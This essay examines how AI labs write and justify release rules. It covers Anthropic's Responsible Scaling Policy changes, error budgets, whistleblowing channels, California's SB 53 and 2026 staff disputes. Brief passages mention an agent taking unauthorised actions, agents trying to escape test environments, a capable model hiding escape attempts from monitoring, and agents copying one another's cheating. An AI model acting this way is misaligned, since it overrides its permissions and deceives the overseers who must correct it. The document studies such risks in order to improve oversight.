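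The policy also penalized falling behind on safety work with a pause in training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

Anthropic hoped this would be a "forcing function", something that makes a company do work it would otherwise put off. The company's best example is ASL-3. To meet that standard, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

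Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, has described why the classifiers needed a rule behind them. One team had to fit them into the product, and another had to keep them cheap to run. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, or decide who deserved an exemption. These people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they all knew that the company's leaders wanted this done, and a Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions across departments. The teams could therefore work towards the same goal without first agreeing about the danger of bioweapons.

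Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without it. Some other companies have built similar classifiers, which might reflect the policy's influence or might mean that labs would have built them anyway. A forcing function can also make people work hard on the wrong target. Karnofsky isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received, and worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew people away from duller security improvements.

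### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

An if-then rule works only if people can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic found this much harder than it expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because knowing the biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway in unclear cases like this.

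The threshold for automating AI research caused even more trouble. Anthropic (2026) announced in its online revision log on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold at the time. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced that threshold with a new one, which a model would cross by compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in how productive researchers are. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company revised the definition again in July to address another case. Suppose the pace of AI progress would have halved because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools doubled it, so the pace stayed the same. Under the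 July definition, this would not cross the threshold.

The confusion grew in the autumn. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on the models it expected to build, and that a document dated the day before the filing had placed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold.

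Both statements can be true, as Zinner says, because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. But an engineer who asked that week whether Anthropic had crossed the line would have needed a long answer. People who disagree about a launch can easily end up arguing about a definition instead.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, analysed the changes for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main ones were these:

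| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Commitments by Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | Broad standards, many undefined | A public "Roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Account of the danger | Reports tied to particular models and thresholds | A "Risk Report" on overall risk every three to six months |

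Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards don't yet match theirs.

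The old promise to pause was never absolute. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. It first covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

### A better policy or a broken promise

Karnofsky's defence is that the old policy would have required protecting a model against the most capable governments, which could have meant pausing development for years. A report from the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of such security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky doesn't think rival companies would have paused too. Because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, pausing alone might have made Anthropic look alarmist while others took the lead. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science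 officer, making a similar point: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Karnofsky also thinks the rule was distorting the company's judgement. He says people felt enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions. Still, this should worry anyone who writes a release rule, because a harsh penalty can make people less honest when they test a model.

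Critics reply that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can drop the commitment when it becomes expensive. Some say Anthropic's employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had relied on it when choosing where to work. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true but has seen few specific examples. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about the new policy, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

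Pressure on the people judging whether a model has crossed the threshold is a good reason to have someone else judge, but a weaker reason to remove the pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body make that decision. That wouldn't have answered Karnofsky's other argument, that pausing alone does no good.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how Anthropic's staff reacted, so we can only infer how the change affected their trust. If Karnofsky is right, engineers can now report a dangerous result without feeling that they are shutting down the company, and they have goals they can reach. That could win over people who found the old standards unrealistic. If the critics are right, an engineer who joined because of the promise to pause has good reason to doubt the Roadmap too, since the company can change it at any time. Both could be right, in which case the company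 improved its policy but lost some trust by doing so. Staff who had always known about the escape clause would have had less reason to feel let down.

Anthropic had made no general promise to pause, but it paused twice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Eadicicco reported that in November it also paused the general release of new advanced models. But the engineers had to rely on their leaders' judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A worried engineer would want to know whose belief counts and what evidence would change it.

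### Google's error budgets

Software engineers already work under a rule that stops launches, and many think it is sensible. At Google, product teams want to release new features quickly, while site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, want fewer changes because changes break things. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the two sides used to settle such disputes informally, so the result might reflect who negotiated better.

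The company's solution is an error budget. The two sides agree on how reliable a service must be, and the budget is the amount of failure left over. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of it. Over 30 days, that is

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

Suppose a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes on the third of the month. The team has 13.2 minutes left and may keep launching, though it will probably be more careful. If another fault uses up the rest, launches stop. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* then allows only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the errors, until the service regains some of its budget or a new month begins.

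Engineers have several reasons to accept this. They agree to the target before anyone knows whose launch it will stop. Google's *Implementing SLOs* adds that the people responsible for meeting the target must also agree that it is achievable. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side can adjust the figures in its favor. The rule also stops reliability engineers from blocking a product team's launch out of general nervousness while budget remains. Google doesn't want a service to beat its target by much, since the extra reliability would cost money and slow new features that users would rather have.

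The target doesn't have to be exactly right. In 2015, a Google engineer advised beginners to pick a "reasonable but arbitrary" threshold. NASA would have found Thiokol's 53°F limit much harder to dismiss if both sides had accepted it six months before the Challenger launch.

These are Google's own descriptions of its method, and they don't include a measured comparison with teams that don't use it. Google Cloud (2018) also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when launches resume. An AI lab that pauses releases but continues development could have the same problem, because the next model will differ more from the last public one. Engineers should ask how the lab plans to handle this during the pause.

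### Why catastrophe has no budget

A lab could use an error budget for some AI failures. The coding agent runs 2,000 times a day, or 60,000 times a month. If the lab tolerates one unauthorised loss of data in 10,000 runs, the monthly budget is six losses, and a seventh stops the release of new versions. The team would need to do better than the target to avoid frequent freezes. If losses occur independently and the true rate is one in 10,000, the agent will exceed its budget by chance in about 39% of months. At half that rate, it will do so in about 3% of months.

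This works because data losses are fairly frequent and countable, and the company can compensate the users. A catastrophe has none of these features. A lab can't use up part of its allowance for human extinction one month and be more careful the next. Nor could it check that it was within its limit. Suppose it tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was that low, and models change in less than a year.

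Google's engineers don't budget for every kind of failure. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If some profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it may be right to shut the app down, even if the number of errors is the same.

A lab could instead budget for warning signs, such as agents trying to escape their test environment. This is worth doing only if the warning signs become more frequent as the danger grows. A capable model that hid its escape attempts would use less of the budget than a clumsy one. So for the worst risks, people have to judge before launch whether the safety argument is good enough. Engineers who like error budgets because they replace opinion with measurement will find this less satisfying, and the lab should admit that it is a different kind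 of rule.

### When a rule becomes paperwork

A release rule can also fail while everyone appears to follow it. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who work on AI, and warned that checklists may be misused unless they fit the needs of the people who fill them in. An obvious misuse is filling one in after the release decision has been made. Suppose a company announces a launch for Monday and sends the team a safety checklist on Friday. One question is whether the team has considered how the product could be misused. Answering no would embarrass the company, so everyone answers yes, and the engineers learn that the question wasn't serious.

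A lab can easily check whether its safety reviews come too late to affect launches by comparing the date on each checklist with the date managers decided to launch. It should also count how often a review changed something. If 40 reviews in a year led to no delays, extra safeguards or smaller releases, the products may all have been fine, but the reviews more likely came too late.

The safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", which is what organisations do in the name of safety, from the safety of the work itself. An organisation can do a lot of safety work without making its operations safer. With colleagues, they call procedures that build up without making anyone safer "safety clutter". After an incident with a coding agent, for example, an AI lab might add a form that requires a threat model, although two older forms already require one. Removing a form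 is harder than adding it, because nobody wants to have cancelled a check shortly before an accident.

Unnecessary requirements waste time and undermine the rules that work. An engineer who knows that two of three forms are useless has little reason to take care over the third. Karnofsky similarly worries that when people think a requirement in a safety policy is unreasonable, they may try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

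Writing things down can still make a product safer. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its staff had to explain in a report why they believed the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the information in one place showed where the biggest weaknesses were. Later, when someone proposed changing the safeguards, colleagues would point out that the change would have to be explained in the next report. A form is much more useful when staff have to give reasons that somebody will read and challenge than when they only have to tick a box.

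### Choices for the rule's author

A lab must first choose between a fixed threshold and judgement. A fixed threshold suits failures that people can count, such as the coding agent's data losses. No single score can establish whether a model is able to help make a biological weapon, and a lab that acts as if one could will keep rewriting its definition. For abilities like this, the lab should rely on judgement but decide in advance who judges, what evidence they must see, and what happens if they can't tell. Anthropic's practice of adding the safeguards in unclear cases is a sensible default.

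The company should also choose a penalty it would really impose. If the only consequence is a pause of several years, people will be reluctant to find that a model has crossed the line. Google's simplest error budget either permits launches or halts them, but the company also describes slowing releases as the budget runs low. A lab could similarly limit a model to its own staff, then to a few hundred customers, before stopping altogether.

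Someone also has to be able to grant exceptions, because a rule with none will eventually block an urgent repair. Thurgood's policy names the exceptions in advance, which are security fixes and highest-priority problems. If the teams disagree about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether to proceed with development and deployment. The board and a separate trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

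That last requirement is a good one because labs can use "our rivals will do it anyway" to excuse almost anything. But a chief executive who answers for revenue is poorly placed to judge exceptions alone, and Anthropic's officer may find it hard to refuse one. A lab could also require the agreement of someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Each exception should expire after one release, and the lab should send it to all technical staff with the reasons for it. Senior managers would then notice a series of waivers like those issued for the shuttle's O-rings.

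Whoever writes the rule must also expect to change it and to explain the change to people who remember the old version. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each new version, which is more than many companies do. In its October 2024 list, the company admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and announced that it would test every six months instead of every three. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That reason is plausible, but an engineer could also suspect that the company doubled the interval because it had missed the deadline.

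In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising all regular staff the complete Risk Reports. At least 200 employees now get the full text, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Engineers who get the redacted version have to trust that the missing passages wouldn't change the conclusion, so the company should have some of the employees who read the full text confirm this to their colleagues in writing.

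Staff will be most suspicious of a change to a release rule that lets the next model through. A lab can reduce that suspicion by applying the old rule to any model it has already started testing and the new rule only to later models. If it can't wait to apply the new rule, it should show staff the old and new wording side by side, name the person who asked for the change, and state whether the current model would have failed under the old rule.

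## Answering staff who disagree

An engineer who suspects that a lab changed a rule to allow a launch needs a safe way to say so and a good chance of getting an answer. Without these, other engineers can't learn anything from a lack of objections.

Suppose each engineer on a team of ten has a 5% chance of finding fault with a sound rationale and a 30% chance of finding fault with a flawed one. If they all speak freely, the chance that nobody objects is 60% for the sound rationale and 3% for the flawed one, so silence is strong evidence that the rationale is sound. But if only one in ten of those who find a fault dares to mention it, those chances rise to 95% and 74%. Silence then gives people almost no reason to believe the lab's rationale, even if it is as good as before.

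### Why better teams can report more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came to the idea of psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish people for speaking up, through a study of hospital drug errors published in 1996. Edmondson compared eight units in two hospitals and expected the better nursing teams to make fewer errors, but the teams with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. A research assistant who didn't know either set of results then observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes far more openly in some than in others. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably hiding fewer mistakes rather than making more.

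Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden. But the same thing could happen at an AI lab. If one team's agents cause 20 faults a month and the team reports 80% of them, it records 16. If another team's agents cause 40 and the team reports 20%, it records 8. A manager who rewards low numbers will reward the second team.

Edmondson's better-known study, from 1999, covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safer asked for more help and feedback and talked more about errors. Teams that did these things got better performance ratings. Most of this evidence came from questionnaires, so it is also possible that doing well makes a team feel safe.

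Later research found limits to the benefits of psychological safety. Sanner and Bunderson pooled earlier studies in 2015 and found that it mattered more where the work required a lot of knowledge, which is encouraging for AI labs. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli reported in 2023 that performance on routine tasks rose with psychological safety up to a point and then fell, though it fell less where team members held one another accountable. In 2011 Pearsall and Ellis studied 126 student teams and found that teams inclined to judge actions by their results were more likely to cheat if their members also felt safe with one another. Trust among colleagues may make it easier to suggest skipping a test as well as to admit a mistake.

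Feeling safe to speak doesn't guarantee an answer either, as Roger Boisjoly found on the night before the Challenger launch.

### Anthropic's reporting policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on how to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees and board members can use it, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, although AIWI still wanted to clarify which outsiders it covers. Anyone covered can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool.

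The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, so a report could easily concern work that Kaplan had an interest in continuing. Reports about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board. For other reports, the scaling policy then in force required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. The board would therefore learn about most reports from the officer's summary, and an engineer couldn't count on the directors seeing a report that the officer considered minor.

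The channel covers only breaches of that one policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it hadn't published. Disagreement isn't a breach, so an engineer couldn't use the channel to complain that a test is pointless. Nor could an engineer use it to object to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause, because a company can change a policy without violating it.

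Still, Anthropic did more than most of its competitors. Of six large AI companies, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy before Anthropic did, in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published fragments or nothing. Anthropic was also the first to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. AIWI wants it to publish how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous, and how often people suffer retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports would suggest that staff don't trust the company with their names.

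They may have reason to be careful. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, reporting internally first would make retaliation about six times as likely. They probably aren't comparable, and one reason for the gap is that an employer can't retaliate against somebody it doesn't know about. An anonymous channel could give internal reporters some of the same protection, as long as the details of the report don't identify them.

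### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a serious risk, and from using contracts or company rules to stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

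Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Sharing the reports themselves is much better than relying on a summary by the officer who handled them.

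An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53 has two large gaps. First, it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who train and ship models. California's general whistleblower law may still protect those engineers if they report something illegal, but an engineer can also see serious danger in legal conduct. Second, SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to newspapers, social media or outside evaluators such as METR.

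A lab could close the first gap by giving all its technical staff the same protection. It should also tell them plainly about the second, since an engineer who has heard only that "the law protects whistleblowers" could lose their job by posting a warning online.

### The disputes of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, resigned publicly on 8 September. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized" what was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

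Two senior colleagues publicly supported much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

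Coxon's accusation was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Coxon told Axios that they hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners (reported in *Scoop* by Mills, 2026). Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both can be true, because Coxon was describing observations and fears, while Anthropic was stating its intentions.

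David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, with an essay in The Atlantic. Robinson argued that better rules wouldn't be enough, although he had helped write the company's own. He had led the safety team's work on transparency and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article, he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current frontier safety framework.

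Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. Robinson wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That reply is compatible with Robinson's criticism, since iterative deployment already involves improving safeguards after each failure. An engineer would learn more from a list of which failures OpenAI is willing to discover by releasing a model and which it isn't.

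The dispute over the dismissals is harder to assess because the two sides disagree about the facts. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it.

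OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It didn't disclose the violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said in a public statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

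The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak reported being told, in person but not in writing, that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says the company granted that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never completed Wang's request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to a news site and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

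Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to settle this. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued, according to 爱范儿, that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it matters a great deal what kind of information they allegedly mishandled. Passing a training method to a competitor and giving an auditor one more log file than allowed could both fit OpenAI's description. The company may have good reasons to withhold the details, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. But its remaining engineers have to work out whether something they do every week could get them fired, and the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

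### When staff think a rule is excessive

All of these public disputes involved people who wanted more caution. Engineers who think a rule is excessive rarely resign over it or make the news. They are more likely to do the minimum the rule requires, or find a way around it. To hear from them, a lab needs a procedure for challenging a rule that can lead to its removal.

Staff who object to a rule should name the rule, the step in its rationale that seems wrong to them, and a result that would settle the disagreement. For example, the lab's coding agent might have to ask before it deletes anything. An engineer might object that people approve these requests without reading them, so the rule takes time and protects nobody, and propose automatic backups instead.

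The lab can't settle this by pointing out that the agent has destroyed no data for a year. The rule may be the reason, or the agent may never have tried. It needs to test the rule and the alternative directly:

1. The objector and the rule's author agree on what would count. They might decide to drop the rule if people stop fewer than half of the harmful deletions and backups recover at least 95% of the files.
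2. Engineers work with the agent on disposable copies of real projects. Among its ordinary requests, the agent makes 200 harmful ones.
3. Somebody else tries to restore the files from backups, whether or not the engineers approved the deletion.
4. A person who neither wrote the rule nor raised the objection compares the results with the agreement and publishes the decision.

If the engineers approve 190 of the 200 harmful requests, the rule has stopped only 5%. The lab should warn the engineers that some requests will be harmful. The warning will probably make them more careful than usual, so a result this bad would strengthen the objection.

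Suppose the backups recover the files in 198 of 200 cases. Allowing for chance, their true success rate is probably above 96%, which is enough under the agreement. But the lab should look at the two failures. If both involved a live database that had changed since the last backup, the lab could drop the rule for ordinary files and keep it for live databases. It should then announce the change with the engineer's name, if the engineer agrees, and say what would lead it to restore the rule.

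When an objection fails, the lab should publish that too. Otherwise the next engineer who thinks of it will assume nobody considered it.

Some rules guard against harms that no experiment can reproduce. An engineer might object to a limit on how long agents can work without supervision, because the reason for it concerns systems far more capable than today's. The lab can at least admit that the rule rests on argument, write down the engineer's counterargument in a form the engineer accepts, and set a date for reviewing both arguments. It can also look for a less burdensome rule that gives the same protection. Even an engineer who never accepts the original reason may suggest a faster way to achieve the rule's purpose.

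### When staff think the company is too lax

Staff who want more caution need a reply before the decision they are worried about, because an answer that arrives after the launch is no use to them. For example, an engineer might argue that a coding agent shouldn't go on sale yet because the lab tested it only on its own, while customers will run it in teams, where agents can copy one another's cheating. The lab could promise the following:

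- Within two working days, the engineer learns the name of the person who will decide.
- Within ten working days, and always before the launch, that person replies in writing with reasons.
- If the reply is late or unconvincing, the engineer can take the objection to a senior person who doesn't answer to the launch's manager and has five working days to respond.
- If they still disagree, a committee of the board receives the objection and both replies in full, not a manager's summary of them.

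The written reply should begin by stating the objection in terms the engineer accepts as fair. It should then give the points the company accepts, its evidence against the others, and the result that would change its decision. One good reply is "We tested the agent alone because the first 500 customers can't run it in teams, and we will test teams before we remove that limit," because the engineer can check whether the limit exists. The company should avoid replies like "We take these concerns very seriously," which it could send in answer to any objection.

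Deciding whether the launch should wait while this goes on is harder. If every objection stopped a launch, a single engineer could block the company for weeks, and people who already think the rules are too strict would be furious. If no objection did, managers could launch before the reply was due. A reasonable compromise is to ask two engineers from other teams whether the objection describes a specific and serious harm. If either thinks it does, the launch waits until the senior person has replied, for up to 15 working days in total. After that the company can go ahead, but someone has to sign the decision.

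The system would be fairly cheap. If 5% of a lab's 2,000 technical staff each raised one objection a year, and each objection took six hours to answer, the lab would spend 600 hours a year, or $120,000 at $200 an hour. The delays would cost more, but a lab that often delays launches should ask why so many serious objections arrive only just before launch.

Coxon objected to the race itself, not to Amodei's view of the danger, and no procedure would have resolved that. A lab can usefully tell such an engineer why it thinks building is better than stopping, and what would make it stop. It may then have to admit that the two of them still disagree and that it is going ahead.

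People who still can't accept the decision should be able to leave without a large financial penalty. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of the company's shares would have vested. Mills reasonably treats this as a sign of sincerity, though Coxon kept shares in OpenAI. But the same vesting schedule gives an equally worried colleague a reason to keep quiet for two more months. A lab could let people who resign over a documented safety objection keep shares in proportion to the time they worked there.

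### Open argument and secrets

Labs have real secrets to protect. An engineer who posts a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, to show that the safeguards are weak, also gives the method to criminals. A leaked training method could help a less careful competitor. They also hold customers' data and employees' private messages, and concern about AI risk doesn't entitle anybody to read them.

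Sometimes the evidence for a public warning is itself confidential. For example, a new training method might make it harder to monitor what a model is planning. An engineer could warn the public that the company may lose its ability to monitor the model, but readers would reasonably ask why, and answering would reveal the confidential method. Without that explanation, the warning would sound as vague as the safety memos that engineers complain about.

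Even people who wanted more freedom to speak have accepted that secrets need protection. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked companies not to punish criticism about risk, and to let staff take concerns to the public, the board, regulators and independent experts, as long as trade secrets were protected. They agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. But they also wanted protection for people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. A company is unlikely to accept that last demand easily, because the person who leaks would also be judging whether the process had failed.

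A lab can't foresee every case, but it can settle many of them before anyone is in trouble. It might publish something like this to its staff:

| Information | Colleagues | Approved outside evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion that the company is too cautious or too reckless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An objection to a published safety rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished test results | Yes, unless marked as restricted | If the written agreement covers them | Only with approval |
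| A confidential training method | People cleared for the project | If the written agreement covers it | No |
| A working way round a safeguard | People who need it to fix the fault | If the written agreement covers it | No |
| Another person's email or personnel file | Only for an assigned task | No | No |

None of this can override a legal right to report to the authorities, and the lab should print that directly below the table.

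The column for outside evaluators needs the most care. An evaluator who can see only what the company approved months earlier won't find much, because an investigation like the one at Hugging Face raises new questions every day. The written agreement should name someone who can approve an extra document the same day. Staff who work with the evaluator should keep a record of what they share, so that if a manager later complains about how they communicated, both sides can compare the record with the agreement.

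Engineers need someone who will answer questions about borderline cases in writing within a day. Anyone who describes the case honestly and follows the answer should not be punished, even if the lab later decides the answer was wrong. Similarly, if an employee asks the company to remove their access to a mailbox and it fails to do so, the request should be on file, and everyone should know that the employee must not open the mailbox in the meantime.

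Someone will eventually break these rules, and may also be a critic of the company. Raising a concern shouldn't protect anyone from the consequences of selling a trade secret. But before a lab dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety objection, a person outside the management chain should examine the evidence and check whether the lab has also dismissed people who committed the same breach but raised no objection. The lab can then tell its staff which written rule the person broke and who checked the evidence, without revealing anything private.

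## Checking whether staff accept the rationale and act on it

A lab has to check what its staff do as well as what they think, because an engineer who objects to a test can be convinced by an honest answer and still skip the test the night before a launch. Other industries have compared the two for more than forty years, mostly with surveys of safety climate.

### What safety climate surveys can predict

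In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar tested a 40-item questionnaire on workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel. It measured how important they thought safe conduct was in their work. Workers at the same company tended to agree with one another, and safety inspectors tended to think better of safety programmes at companies with high scores.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the research that followed. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39. For individuals the correlation was only −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups, but only 2% between individuals. This may be because one person's accidents depend heavily on luck, which partly evens out across a group.

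Climate had a stronger link with safe behaviour, at about 0.5. But people mostly reported their own behaviour, and someone who wants to seem careful can give flattering answers to every question. The group figure for accidents is more trustworthy, because 11 of the 13 studies behind it used medical or official records.

Accidents also change how people answer safety climate surveys. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from studies that counted them afterwards. Injuries predicted a group's later climate score slightly better (−0.29) than the score predicted later injuries (−0.24). An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the opposite, but it mixed individuals' answers with group averages. Climate seems to predict injuries, but only modestly, and a low score may reflect a past accident as easily as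 it predicts a future one.

If a lab surveys a team the week after the team's agent deleted a customer's database, the deletion will probably have lowered the score, so a low score wouldn't show that the team's attitudes caused the deletion. The lab would learn more by surveying every team regularly and comparing each result with the team's incidents over the next few months. It shouldn't extend the comparison over years, because Beus and colleagues found that safety climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period.

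They also found that many questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was, which made the link with past injuries look stronger than it should. Drilling for oil at sea is risky even under excellent managers. Similarly, an engineer who thinks AI could kill everyone may still think their own lab is careful, so a lab should ask separately about the danger and about its own conduct.

These studies covered workers such as fishermen, miners and nurses, who can themselves be injured at work. An AI engineer who skips a test mostly endangers strangers, so the correlations may be weaker at a lab.

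### What managers say and what they reward

Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries (−0.30) among the parts of safety climate that Beus and colleagues could test. Managers can't create that view just by announcing that safety comes first, because workers also see what happens when safety and the schedule conflict.

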